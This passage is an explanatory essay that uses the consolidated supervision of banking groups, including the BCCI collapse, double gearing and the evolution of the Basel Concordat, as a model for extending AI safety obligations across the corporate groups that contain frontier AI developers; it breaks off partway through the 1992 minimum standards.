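# Consolidated supervision of financial groups as a model for group-wide AI safety obligations

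## What does it mean to supervise a group rather than a single company?

Consolidated supervision is the oversight of a whole group of companies as if it were one enterprise, in addition to the separate oversight of each licensed company inside it. Bank regulators developed the practice as banks spread across borders and into other lines of business, and they made it a condition of operating abroad after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991. The practice is needed because legislators and regulators usually place duties on companies one at a time, while money, staff and decisions move through groups. Technology groups that build the most capable AI systems now present the same difficulty.

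### Separate companies, separate duties

A corporate group consists of a parent company and its subsidiaries, which are the companies it controls, usually because it holds most of their voting shares. Subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies, and all the companies in the group are affiliates of one another. Each company is a separate legal person with its own property, contracts, debts and licences, even though the group may look to a customer like a single business with one brand and one head office.

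Most companies also give their owners limited liability. A shareholder can lose what it paid for its shares, but creditors cannot pursue it for the rest of the company's debts. Akey and Appel (2019), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, note that this has been a defining feature of many businesses for more than 150 years and is often credited with economic growth and the development of capital markets. The rule protects not only a pensioner who owns a hundred shares but also a parent company that owns all of them.

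*U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, shows how far that protection goes. The U.S. government sued CPC International for the cost of cleaning up waste from a chemical plant that had belonged to Ott II, a defunct CPC subsidiary. The trial court found CPC liable, in large part because CPC had chosen Ott II's directors and filled its executive ranks with CPC officials. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, holding that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. Congress had not changed that rule in the cleanup statute, and the Court said a legislature that wants to displace so basic a principle must address it directly.

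The protection has exceptions. A court can "pierce the corporate veil", or disregard the separation between company and owner, when the owner has misused the company, most notably for fraud. A parent is also liable for its own actions. CPC would have been liable as an operator of the plant if its own people had managed the plant's waste, and the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back partly because one CPC agent had played a conspicuous role in handling the plant's toxic risks. Similarly, under English law, a parent can be liable for a subsidiary's actions through the ordinary principles of tort, the law of civil wrongs (*Lungowe v Vedanta Resources*).

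Duties can differ even between organisations that share a name and a logo. In 2003 Congress began funding HIV/AIDS work abroad on the condition that recipients adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Ten years later the Supreme Court held that the condition violated the free-speech rights of American recipients. Those recipients then sought the same exemption for their foreign affiliates, but the Court refused in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc* (2020). The majority reasoned that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and that separately incorporated organisations are separate legal units with their own rights and obligations. It declined to make an exception for affiliates with the same brand. Three justices dissented because they thought the case concerned the American organisations'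 own speech. As a result, the foreign members of a single network of charities had to adopt a policy from which its American members were exempt.

A duty placed on one company applies only to that company unless somebody extends it. A regulator that licenses a bank can give orders to the bank, but it has no automatic authority over the parent that sets the bank's strategy or the sister company that runs the bank's computers.

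### Solo and consolidated supervision

Solo supervision means supervising one licensed company on the basis of its own accounts and conduct. Much of it consists of enforcing prudential rules, which are meant to keep a financial firm sound. Examples are a minimum level of capital and a limit on how much the firm may lend to any one borrower. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money in the business, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors have to.

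The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which national bank supervisors agree common standards, accepted in its *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments (Concordat)* (1983) that supervisors cannot be fully satisfied that a bank is sound unless they can examine all of its business worldwide. The committee's current definition of consolidated supervision, in *Consolidated supervision* (2026), covers all the risks a bank runs, "wherever they are booked", and includes non-bank companies and financial affiliates as well as branches and subsidiaries.

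The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024) distinguishes between a consolidated view and a group-wide view. A consolidated view covers the bank and the other companies in its banking group, while a group-wide view also covers risks from companies outside the banking group, such as an industrial firm under the same parent. In ordinary use, "consolidated supervision" often covers both.

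Solo supervision remains necessary when supervisors also oversee the group. A group can have ample capital in total while one subsidiary is short, because tax rules, minority shareholders or foreign regulators may prevent money from moving to where the loss is. Depositors have their claim on the bank, so a surplus locked up in a sister company is of little use to them. Toronto Centre's *Group-Wide Consolidated Supervision in Bank and Financial Groups* (2016), a teaching note for supervisors, therefore treats consolidated supervision as a complement to solo supervision that cannot replace it. It also makes clear that the wider scope does not put every company in the group under full bank regulation. An unregulated parent might have to disclose who owns it, satisfy the supervisor that its controllers are fit to own a bank, and report its dealings with the bank, without having to meet all the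 bank's other requirements.

A group that operates in several countries has several supervisors. The home authority, in the country where the bank or its group is based, is responsible for consolidated supervision. A host authority supervises the operations that a foreign bank has opened in its territory. How the two divide the work depends heavily on legal form. A branch is legally part of the bank, so judging its solvency means judging the whole bank, and that task falls mainly to the home authority. A subsidiary is a company under local law. The host authority supervises its solvency, while the home authority assesses whether its troubles could bring down the parent. Moving operations from a branch into a subsidiary therefore changes who supervises what, even if the desks and staff stay the same.

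### Counting the same capital twice

The clearest argument for consolidated supervision is arithmetical. Suppose a parent bank raises 100 in capital from outside shareholders, and prudential rules require it to hold 80 against the risks of its own business. It spends 60 of the 100 on all the shares of a new subsidiary bank, whose own business requires 60 in capital. If the rules that apply to each company separately let the parent keep counting its full 100, because the shares are an asset worth 60, both companies meet their requirements.

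| | Parent alone | Subsidiary alone | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Requirement | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +20 | 0 | −40 |

Adding the two solo figures gives capital of 160 against a requirement of 140, but this counts the parent's 60 again as the subsidiary's capital. Without the double counting, the group has 100 + 60 − 60 = 100, the amount that outside shareholders paid in, which is 40 less than it needs.

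The shortfall matters when losses arrive. If the subsidiary loses its 60, the parent's shares in it become worthless and the parent's capital drops to 40, half of what its own business requires. The same loss therefore puts the parent in breach, although both companies passed their capital tests the day before.

Supervisors call this double gearing. The Joint Forum (2001), a committee of banking, insurance and securities supervisors, defined it as occurring whenever one company holds regulatory capital issued by another company in the same group and the issuer is allowed to count that capital as its own. Excluding holdings within the group from the capital calculation corrects for this. A quicker check on the parent alone values its stake in the subsidiary at zero. In the example, that leaves the parent with 40 against a requirement of 80, a shortfall of 40.

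The longer the chain of ownership, the more times the same capital can be counted. In one of the Joint Forum's illustrations, an insurer owns a bank and the bank owns a securities firm. Together they appear to have capital of 2,900 against a requirement of 2,000. Counting the capital only once reduces the total to 2,150 and the surplus from 900 to 150.

Another of its examples bears more directly on companies that no regulator licenses. A holding company with 300 of shareholders' money borrows 800 and invests all 1,100 as share capital in a bank, an insurer and a leasing company. The bank now has eight times the capital it needs, and the insurer has exactly enough, but the group as a whole is 150 short of the capital it needs. Most of the bank's capital is money the parent borrowed, and the leasing company, which is unregulated, has too little capital for its risks. A supervisor who read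 only the accounts of the bank and the insurer would see neither problem. The committee has since replaced these papers with the Joint Forum's *Principles for the supervision of financial conglomerates* (2012), but the arithmetic still holds.

### Contagion, arbitrage and opacity

Capital is only part of the case for supervising a group, because losses also spread between affiliates. They often spread through intra-group transactions, which are the loans, transfers, guarantees and services that companies in a group provide to each other. The Joint Forum's *Intra-Group Transactions and Exposures Principles* (1999) credits these transactions with lower costs and better control of funding, and notes that such benefits are often the reason for building a group. Losses can spread even without a contract, since a bank may rescue an affiliate it has no obligation to support if letting the affiliate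 fail would damage the bank's own name. A company may therefore feel compelled to pay more for its affiliates than it owes under limited liability.

Groups can also choose which company, in which country, records a piece of business, and they have a reason to prefer the place with the lightest rules. Regulators call this arbitrage. For example, when US law barred banks from paying interest on business checking accounts, the Basel Committee says, many banks kept branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands that were little more than a brass plate. Each evening they moved customers' balances to those branches, where they could lawfully pay interest, and the next day they moved the money back. These banks acted openly and used their own branches, but the Committee warns that owners who control banks in two countries can shift bad loans from one to the other to keep them away from a supervisor's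 attention.

Then there are groups whose structure defeats examination altogether. Here the Basel Committee lists features that should worry a licensing authority:

- a structure too complex to give a clear view of the whole business;
- ultimate owners whom the supervisor cannot identify;
- companies in places where secrecy laws block access to information;
- significant business in places with weak supervision;
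- no natural home base for the group.

None of these proves wrongdoing, but they mean that a supervisor who finds the licensed bank in good order has learned little about the risks around it. Toronto Centre concludes that supervisors should disallow structures of this kind. Examining them later is not enough, because the licence gives the supervisor most of its leverage over companies that it does not otherwise regulate.

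Banking supervisors still face these problems. Looking back on the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Joint Forum acknowledged that rules and oversight had sometimes failed to cover everything financial groups were doing, and it named unregulated companies inside those groups as one of the difficulties.

### The question for AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model takes very large amounts of computing power, and people can use the result for many purposes, from writing software to answering scientific questions. Some of those uses are dangerous, and the developer cannot list them all in advance.

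Developers have responded by publishing safety frameworks. A framework sets out how a developer will test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and how it will decide what safeguards those capabilities require. These may include tighter security around the model, limits on who can use it, or a delay before release. Frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but some legislatures have started to require them.

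Many decisions that affect safety may be made outside the developer. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, which also runs a search engine, a video platform and a cloud-computing business. In a hypothetical group, the parent pays for the data centres and sets the launch date, the developer trains the model, a sister company builds it into a phone assistant, and a start-up the group bought last year retrains a copy for its own customers. The developer's legal duties cover the phone team's work if the team is a department of the developer, much as a bank's duties cover a branch. If the team works for a separate company, those duties don't apply unless the framework, a contract or a statute extends them, even though the engineers, the model and the risk may be identical. If a framework or statute binds only the developer, what covers the parent, the product divisions and the companies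 the group acquires?

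## How did BCCI escape effective supervision?

Supervisors in several countries each oversaw part of BCCI, but none supervised the whole group. Its founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, spread the group across so many countries that every authority could say another should be in charge. Regulators argued for more than ten years about who should take the role, while the fraud inside BCCI grew into what British ministers later called the largest in banking history.

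### Two banks, two auditors and a London head office

The group began in September 1972 with a single Luxembourg company, BCCI SA, which opened its first London office two months later. According to the House of Lords judgment in *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), a case that depositors brought after the collapse, a Luxembourg holding company became BCCI SA's parent in 1974, and the group added a second main bank, BCCI Overseas, in the Cayman Islands in 1975.

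Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons in November 1992 that by the end BCCI SA had 47 branches in 13 countries, BCCI Overseas had 63 branches in 28 countries, and other companies under the holding company had 255 banking offices in 28 countries. He added that BCCI did little business in either Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands (Hansard, 1992).

Abedi and his senior managers worked in London. A Bank of England official who spent a week with them in December 1985 was certain afterward that BCCI's real head office was six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street, where they managed assets of $15 billion. The official wrote in a memorandum that Luxembourg was part of BCCI's history and Grand Cayman was a tax haven for booking transactions. The memorandum appears in *The Regulators*, a chapter of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The BCCI Affair* (1992), better known as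 the Kerry-Brown report.

Until 1987, BCCI also split its audit between two firms, one for the Luxembourg side and one for the Cayman side, so no outside accountant was responsible for auditing the whole group. Price Waterhouse took over the audit of the entire group in June 1987.

BCCI also secretly owned banks in the United States, which it bought through nominees, people who posed as the owners of shares that belonged to BCCI. It would lend a wealthy client the money to buy a bank and take the bank's shares as security. If the client never repaid, BCCI had paid for the bank and had the claim on its shares, but the client's name was on the application to the regulators. A group of Middle Eastern investors bought Financial General Bankshares this way, through the company CCAH, and renamed it First American. Another nominee, Ghaith Pharaon, acquired the National Bank of Georgia in 1978 and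 the Independence Bank in California in 1985.

### Why each regulator looked to another

Luxembourg had the strongest formal claim to be the home authority, since the parent company and one of the two main banks were Luxembourg companies. But Luxembourg officials estimated that 98 per cent of the group's activities fell outside their jurisdiction, and they had no right to obtain BCCI's records in Britain.

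The Cayman Islands authorities licensed BCCI's second main bank. *The Regulators* says that they did not regulate any bank they licensed, and that this was why banks went there. That may be a little too sweeping, because a Cayman supervisor had taken part in discussions about BCCI by 1990, but nobody has claimed that the Cayman authorities oversaw the group.

The Bank of England regarded BCCI SA as a foreign bank with British branches. It therefore saw itself as only a host authority and considered Luxembourg responsible for judging the bank's soundness. Section 3(5) of the Banking Act 1979 made this position easier to maintain by allowing the Bank of England to rely on a foreign supervisor's assurance that a bank had suitable managers and ran its business prudently. It could do so only if the bank's principal place of business was abroad and the Bank of England was satisfied with the nature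 and scope of the foreign supervision.

In the United States, BCCI's visible business was a set of small branches that could not take deposits from Americans. Individual states licensed them, and the Federal Reserve had no jurisdiction over them. The Federal Reserve did have authority over the purchase of Financial General Bankshares, and in 1981 it had substantial circumstantial evidence that BCCI was behind the buyers. It approved the purchase after the buyers and their lawyers gave assurances that BCCI was neither financing nor directing it. It was also reassured when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department said they had no objection to the shareholders.

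Other American agencies held information that the Federal Reserve needed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks, had reports in 1981 that BCCI might be using nominees, but inadvertently failed to pass them on. The CIA told the Treasury in 1985 and 1986 that BCCI owned First American, but the Treasury did not tell the Federal Reserve. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation approved Pharaon's application to buy the Independence Bank without asking the other two banking agencies what they knew of him. It did this even though it knew that he held shares in BCCI and that he planned to put a former BCCI officer in charge.

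### From a licence to a closure, 1979–1991

The Bank of England distrusted BCCI early on. BCCI grew from four British offices in 1973 to 45 in 1977, and by 1978 the Bank of England had stopped it from opening more. The Banking Act 1979 created Britain's first formal licensing system for banks, which ranked recognised banks above licensed deposit-takers and set easier criteria for the latter. BCCI SA applied for recognition on the day the Act came into force, 1 October 1979. On 19 June 1980 the Bank of England refused recognition but granted a licence, relying on Luxembourg's supervision under section 3(5). Lord Hope, one of the judges in *Three Rivers*, noted that by then BCCI SA's principal place of business was in the United Kingdom. If so, section 3(5) did not apply, because it covered only institutions whose principal place of business was abroad.

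Officials at the Bank of England knew the arrangement was unsatisfactory. Brian Gent, the deputy head of banking supervision, argued in a paper that BCCI should have its legal home in the United Kingdom, where British authorities could deal with it properly. Some time later, the Bank of England put a revised version of this proposal to BCCI, but dropped the matter when Abedi rejected it in 1984.

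In 1985 Luxembourg officials suggested that the Bank of England require BCCI to put its British business into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead regulator. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, an executive director, later explained the reasoning to members of Parliament: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." In the memorandum from Leadenhall Street, an official concluded that the Bank of England was in effect BCCI's main supervisor. To avoid that role, the official proposed offering BCCI a British company and full recognition if it moved its central staff out of London.

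At about the same time, the Bank of England learned of losses in BCCI's central treasury, which traded in financial and commodity markets. The depositors in *Three Rivers* put the losses at about $285 million, and the Kerry-Brown report states that they had nearly wiped out BCCI's capital. The treasury moved to Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family held deposits and shares in BCCI. The move took the riskiest part of the business further from the officials best placed to examine it. Nelson told the Commons that the Bank of England had insisted on the move, whereas the Senate committee wrote that the Bank had merely not objected.

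Because no authority was willing to lead, Luxembourg pressed for a college, a group of supervisors who would meet regularly to discuss BCCI. The college was formed in 1987 and first met in April 1988. Its members heard about BCCI's very large loans to a few borrowers, including the shareholders of CCAH, but asked for no plan to reduce them. They also discussed inviting more countries, possibly including the United States. Swaleh Naqvi, one of BCCI's most senior executives, objected that a bigger college would be unmanageable and said he wanted a single supervisor to oversee the group on a consolidated basis. But a bigger college might have included the Federal Reserve, which would have recognised the significance of the CCAH loans. A year later, Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest, and again neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of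 England proposed any specific action.

In October 1988 American authorities in Tampa, Florida, arrested seven BCCI officials on charges that included laundering drug money. The case was public enough that in January 1990 a member of Parliament asked John Major, then Chancellor, whether he was satisfied with the supervision of the bank (*Mr Major's Parliamentary Answer on the Bank of Credit and Commerce International*, John Major Archive, 1990). That month BCCI SA and BCCI Overseas pleaded guilty to money laundering and conspiracy, and the Bank of England let BCCI SA keep its authorisation.

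The auditors' warnings became much more serious in early 1990, when Price Waterhouse told Roger Barnes, the Bank of England's head of banking supervision, that it doubted the honesty of BCCI's senior managers. In April it reported that some transactions were "false and deceitful" and that it could not yet tell how far the fraud went. Price Waterhouse signed the 1989 accounts because the government of Abu Dhabi promised $1.2 billion and a guarantee against losses. The Bank of England let BCCI stay open and agreed that it could move its headquarters, senior officers and records to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators later could not reach them.

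In June 1990 Luxembourg finally told the holding company and BCCI SA to leave the country within 12 to 15 months. The Cayman supervisor said that BCCI Overseas would then have to leave as well. BCCI, its owners in Abu Dhabi and the Bank of England worked on a plan to replace the dozens of companies with three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. The plan would have divided BCCI again, even though supervisors had learned over the years that they could not understand it in pieces.

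A criminal investigation in New York helped end these negotiations. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, had obtained some of the audit reports and told the Federal Reserve that BCCI had lent heavily against First American's shares. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation in January 1991. In March the Bank of England ordered Price Waterhouse to investigate under section 41 of the Banking Act 1987, and on 24 June the Bank received an account of widespread fraud. It abandoned the restructuring four days later, and on 5 July 1991 supervisors in several countries closed BCCI.

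When BCCI was closed, its books showed $16 billion of assets, but much of that was worth far less. Its 25 British branches held deposits of £1.85 billion, and about 30 local authorities lost a total of £81.8 million. Britain's deposit protection scheme paid each person no more than £15,000. For the rest, creditors had to wait for the liquidators, who in 1992 expected them to recover 30 to 40 per cent of their money, including a contribution from Abu Dhabi. Payments went on for years, and MEED's *Big bills still to be paid* reported a third distribution of more than $1 billion.

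### What Bingham and the Senate committee found

Two weeks after the closure, the British government announced an inquiry and appointed Lord Justice Bingham, a senior judge, to run it. His report, *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992), covered the conduct of the British authorities rather than the full history of the bank. He took evidence in private from more than 200 witnesses but had no power to compel anyone to appear.

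Bingham criticised the Bank of England heavily. He thought it had been slow to impose a suitable form of supervision on BCCI and had relied on Luxembourg for too long. Some of his criticism was personal, as extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992) show. Bingham wrote that Barnes's calm reaction to the auditors' warning revealed "a rooted unwillingness to believe ill of BCCI". Barnes then failed to mention the warning to the outside experts who advised the Bank of England on supervision. Bingham also thought the Bank of England had relied too much on auditors for work that the law had given to the supervisor, but he accepted its decision to close BCCI in July 1991. He also blamed Price Waterhouse and the Abu Dhabi shareholders for not telling the Bank of England plainly what they had discovered.

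Bingham thought the most important lesson was that the law should forbid banking groups whose structure prevents supervisors from seeing how they do business. According to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1992), Bingham opposed tighter supervision of all banks and wanted supervisors to concentrate on suspect ones.

The Kerry-Brown report reached similar conclusions but was harsher. It found that the Federal Reserve had trusted false assurances in 1981 and missed later warnings, but had investigated diligently from January 1991. The committee criticized the Bank of England most harshly, accusing it of withholding information from the Federal Reserve in 1990 and delaying the American investigation by about eight months. It called the tentative agreement to the three-bank plan "extraordinarily poor judgment". The committee wrote that even after the authorities knew of losses in the billions,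 none of them had a picture of the whole group or considered BCCI mainly its own problem. It credited Morgenthau, not the regulators, with bringing BCCI down.

Accounts differ most sharply over the 15 months between April 1990 and BCCI's closure. The Senate committee concluded that the Bank of England had "inadvertently become partner to a cover-up" by keeping quiet about what it knew while new customers kept depositing money. The Chancellor said Bingham's report showed there had been no cover-up or bad faith. Nelson complained that Kerry had not sought evidence from the British side. According to The Independent, the Bank of England dismissed the committee's findings as "bizarre".

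The two accounts agree on more of the facts than this exchange suggests. Both accept that the auditors raised the alarm in early 1990 and that the Bank of England chose a rescue. In *Three Rivers*, Lord Steyn went further and called it indisputable that the Bank of England knew from April 1990 that BCCI was in imminent danger of collapse unless there was a real prospect of an effective rescue. But Bingham's evidence suggests that the Bank of England did not grasp the full extent of the fraud until June 1991.

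The courts never settled whether the Bank of England had acted in bad faith. Because the Banking Act 1987 protected the Bank from claims of ordinary negligence, the claimants had to prove dishonesty. The House of Lords allowed the case to go to trial, but the liquidators eventually dropped it, as Investment Executive's *BCCI liquidators drop case against Bank of England* reports. The outcome counts against the claim that British officials acted dishonestly, but it has little bearing on whether they supervised BCCI well.

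### Missing powers, unused powers or an unstoppable fraud?

John Major, who was Prime Minister when BCCI closed, blamed the collapse on "a gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud", not on poor regulation by the Bank of England or anyone else (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI*, 1993). Bingham gave this view some support, writing that until late in the story it would have taken considerable imagination to suspect fraud on anything like the scale that emerged. BCCI's managers lied to auditors and regulators for years, and in the United States routine checks with police and intelligence agencies turned up nothing against Pharaon.

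But a supervisor did not need to discover the fraud to see that nobody could supervise BCCI. Around 1976 John Heimann, then New York State's chief bank regulator, investigated a young man of modest means who had applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. Heimann found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts, so he could not establish its true financial position. He stopped the application, although he had no proof of fraud. The Bank of England had much of the same information when it granted the 1980 licence. Major's account therefore explains the size of the hidden losses better than it explains the licence.

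Some regulators lacked the powers they needed. Luxembourg's regulators could not see the records in London, and the Federal Reserve could not examine BCCI's state-licensed branches until Congress changed the law in 1991. Yet Luxembourg could tell the group to leave, as it did in 1990, and that threat might have been more effective in 1980, when BCCI was smaller. The argument that regulators lacked powers is weakest for Britain. Bingham read the 1979 Act to mean that if the Bank of England could not find out how a group did its business, it was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence". He was also not persuaded that the Bank lacked the necessary powers at the time he wrote, although he supported an explicit rule if anyone doubted it. The government promised legislation to remove the doubt. In the House of Lords, Lord Peston replied that if the legislation was right, the people who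 used it must have failed.

At least for the Bank of England, the evidence best fits the explanation that it had powers it did not use. After the Tampa guilty pleas, it considered revoking BCCI's licence but received internal legal advice that Bingham thought wrong. He found that the Bank generally exaggerated the conditions it had to meet before it could act. It did act against other institutions. Nelson told the Commons that in about six years it had revoked 17 authorisations, restricted 28 and pressed 18 more institutions into surrendering theirs. BCCI was an exception, and its supervision by a college made it a very unusual one. Terence Higgins, who had chaired the Commons committee that investigated the affair, said that no other bank in the world had received such an arrangement. He thought the Bank of England should have told BCCI to find a proper home or close.

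Defenders of the Bank of England argued, with some force, that closing a bank causes losses at once, while a rescue may avoid them. The law also required the Bank to consider depositors' interests before it used its powers. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, its Governor, argued in The Independent's *Bank 'learnt lessons' from BCCI* that critics would have condemned him for causing needless losses if he had closed BCCI in 1990. He was probably right about the critics, since even in July 1991 some people said the closure was premature, as the Chancellor acknowledged in Hansard (1991). Nelson added that an earlier closure might have hurt more people, because BCCI's gross assets had shrunk from $23.5 billion to $16 billion.

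That argument works for a closure in the late 1980s but not for 1980, before BCCI's great expansion, when a refusal or a strict condition would have affected far fewer depositors. It also leaves out people who had not yet opened accounts. The Bank of England justified the 1991 closure as necessary to protect existing and potential depositors, and potential depositors in April 1990 had the same claim to protection.

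The structure of supervision explains much of why regulators left their powers unused. An authority that took charge of BCCI would have had to answer for everything it did in dozens of countries, without being sure it could control the bank, while one that left the job to somebody else could still defend each of its own decisions. No law or agreement required any regulator to look at all the decisions about BCCI together. The Independent observed in 1992 that each decision in Bingham's account was understandable by itself, but found it astounding that no regulator had stood back and considered them as a whole.

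A single lead supervisor would have removed that excuse, though it might not have caught the fraud. The Kerry-Brown report warned that BCCI's deceptions would have been just as hard to penetrate if it had been based solely in the Cayman Islands. Supervising a whole group also depends on knowing which companies belong to it, and BCCI had paid to hide its ownership of the Independence Bank, one of its American purchases. Regulators examined the bank regularly, and from 1988 they found bad property investments, poor records and overstated capital. They made Pharaon put in some $46 million, but still did not suspect that he was holding the bank for BCCI. When it failed in January 1992, the insurance fund lost an estimated $130 million to $140 million.

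## How did consolidated supervision become an international rule?

The Basel Committee adopted the principle of consolidated supervision in 1979, twelve years before BCCI collapsed, and the European Community wrote it into law for some banking groups in 1983. Until 1991, a country that ignored the principle risked little more than criticism from other supervisors, but after BCCI's collapse other countries could refuse to let that country's banks in.

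### Dividing the work, 1974–75

In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank whose failure shook confidence in banks in other financial centres. Franklin National Bank, once the twentieth largest in the United States, closed that October. Laifer (1992), in *Putting the Super Back in the Supervision of International Banking, Post-BCCI*, credits these crises with convincing regulators that national banking systems depended on one another.

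At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of large industrial economies, set up the committee that became the Basel Committee. Cooke (1981) recalls in *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities* that European supervisors had already formed an informal group in 1972.

The Committee completed its first agreement, later known as the Concordat, in September 1975. Peter Cooke, by then the Committee's chairman, made it public in March 1981. Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a collection of conference papers, reprints the text. The Committee's basic aim was to let no foreign banking establishment escape supervision, so it divided the work between home and host authorities. The agreement introduced the split by legal form, with the home authority mainly responsible for the solvency of branches and the host authority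 mainly responsible for that of subsidiaries. The host would also take the lead on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due.

The 1975 text did not require anyone to supervise a banking group as a whole. The Committee admitted that it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every case and that gaps would remain, for example where one country classified a company as a bank and another did not. It also asked governments to relax bank secrecy laws and let supervisors inspect their banks' offices abroad, and it was still making both requests in 1996.

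### The 1979 principle

By October 1978 the Basel Committee had told the governors that supervisors could best monitor a bank's capital and risks by consolidating its affiliates' figures with its own, according to the Committee's *Treatment of minority participations in the consolidation of banks' balance sheets* (1979). The principle that supervisors must be able to examine a bank's worldwide business comes from the Committee's short paper *Consolidated Supervision of Banks' International Activities* (March 1979).

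The Committee wanted consolidation because a bank could otherwise increase its lending by opening subsidiaries in countries with weaker capital rules. Suppose the home country requires capital equal to 10 per cent of a bank's loans, and the host country requires only 5 per cent. A bank with 100 in capital can lend 1,000 at home. If it puts 20 of that capital into a foreign subsidiary, and each authority looks only at its own bank, the parent can still lend 1,000 and the subsidiary can lend another 400, because the 20 is counted twice. If the home authority subtracts the 20 from the parent's capital, it is counted only once, but the group can still lend 800 at home and 400 abroad, or 1,200. Consolidation applies the 10 per cent rule to the whole group, which brings the limit back to 1,000.

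The Committee wanted supervisors to consolidate every subsidiary in which a bank held a majority. Most members preferred to judge minority stakes case by case, according to how much control the bank really had. In June 1979 the president of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, wrote on the governors' behalf urging supervisors to adopt the principle. A month later supervisors from many more countries discussed the principle at a conference described in the Bank of England's *International Conference of Banking Supervisors* (1979).

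National practice lagged behind when the European Commission proposed a directive on the subject. The Commission found that only Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom extensively used consolidated supervision. Belgium and France allowed it but rarely practised it, Denmark applied it to some ratios, and Italy, West Germany, Greece and Luxembourg had no provision for it. The Commission's notes, which the Ente Luigi Einaudi volume also reprints, reflect poorly on the Bank of England's reliance on Luxembourg when it licensed BCCI in June 1980.

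### What Banco Ambrosiano changed

Banco Ambrosiano, a bank in Milan, collapsed in 1982. The Bank of Italy took responsibility for rescuing Ambrosiano's Italian business but not its operations abroad, and Luxembourg disclaimed responsibility for the subsidiary there. In May 1983 the Committee replaced the Concordat. Laifer presents the new version as partly a reaction to the scandal, and many people have since done the same.

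The Basle Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), however, says the Committee rewrote the Concordat mainly because the governors had accepted the principle of consolidation, and it does not mention Ambrosiano. The dates support this explanation, since the Committee had adopted the principle three years before Ambrosiano failed.

Ambrosiano probably influenced the new passages on holding companies. Its Luxembourg subsidiary was a holding company, not a bank, and the 1975 Concordat did not cover such companies. In 1983 the Committee told home authorities to make sure that any holding company in the middle of a banking group was adequately supervised, or else to stop the parent bank from operating it. That instruction closely fits the Ambrosiano case, but this does not prove that the case prompted it.

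The revision also made the solvency of foreign subsidiaries a joint responsibility of home and host authorities, and each was to assess the other's supervision. A host authority that found home supervision inadequate was to discourage the foreign bank from operating in its territory, forbid it to do so if the law allowed, or impose conditions. A home authority that found host supervision inadequate was to extend its own supervision or discourage its bank from continuing to operate there.

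The text was much weaker on groups like BCCI, which had a holding company at the top and banks in several countries. Their supervisors had only to "endeavour to coordinate", and no supervisor had to take charge. Laifer rightly regards this exception as a void in home-country responsibility, because a group could fall under it by choosing its legal structure.

Two months earlier, in *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), the Basle Committee had considered banks that, like BCCI, were incorporated in one country and did most of their business elsewhere. It advised that if no home authority took satisfactory responsibility for such a bank, a host might need to treat its application like one from a bank with inadequate supervision or none. That could mean refusing a licence or insisting that the local operation be independent of its parent. But the advice concerned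 new applications, and BCCI already had dozens of British branches.

### Exchanging information, 1984–90

Supervisors from about 75 countries outside the G10 endorsed the revised Concordat in Rome in September 1984. Its content was already public by then. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, described it in *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), including the consolidation principle and the host supervisor's duty to be satisfied with a foreign bank's home supervision before the bank opens in the host country. The GAO still thought the Committee should publish more about its work.

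Supervisors had agreed to cooperate but often did not talk to each other. The Basle Committee and a group of offshore banking supervisors worked on the problem from the mid-1980s and circulated recommendations in 1987. They reissued these in 1990 as *Information Flows Between Banking Supervisory Authorities*, a supplement to the Concordat. They had found that host authorities lacked staff and did not know what the home authority would want to hear. Home authorities saw little reason to ask about a small foreign office that was causing no trouble. But a problem too small to show up in a group's consolidated figures could grow into a serious loss, and the host was often better placed to notice it.

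The supplement therefore advised host authorities to check routinely that the home authority had no objection before licensing a foreign bank. If a host could not get a positive answer, it was to consider refusing the application, supervising the bank more closely or attaching conditions to its licence. The two authorities were to tell each other about serious problems. The supplement also said that new foreign offices should normally have an outside auditor, preferably the firm that audited the parent.

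The Committee issued the supplement in April 1990, the same month that Price Waterhouse reported false transactions at BCCI. It complained that banks of doubtful standing still found it too easy to open offices in some countries, but stressed that its recommendations were best practice, not minimum legal requirements.

### The four minimum standards of 1992

After BCCI closed, the Committee began to consider penalties. *Bank for International Settlements Considers Sanctions Against Central Banks* (March 1992), a news report, described one proposal under which banks would lose the right to operate through branches in the main industrial countries if their home country did not enforce the new standards.

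The Basle Committee published its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* in July 1992. It maintained that the Concordat's principles were still sound and that supervisors needed to make a greater effort to apply them. It therefore turned some of those principles into standards that G10 supervisors would "expect each other to observe".

**A capable home authority.** The first standard was that a home authority capable of consolidated supervision should supervise every international bank and banking group. To meet it, the authority needed three capabilities:

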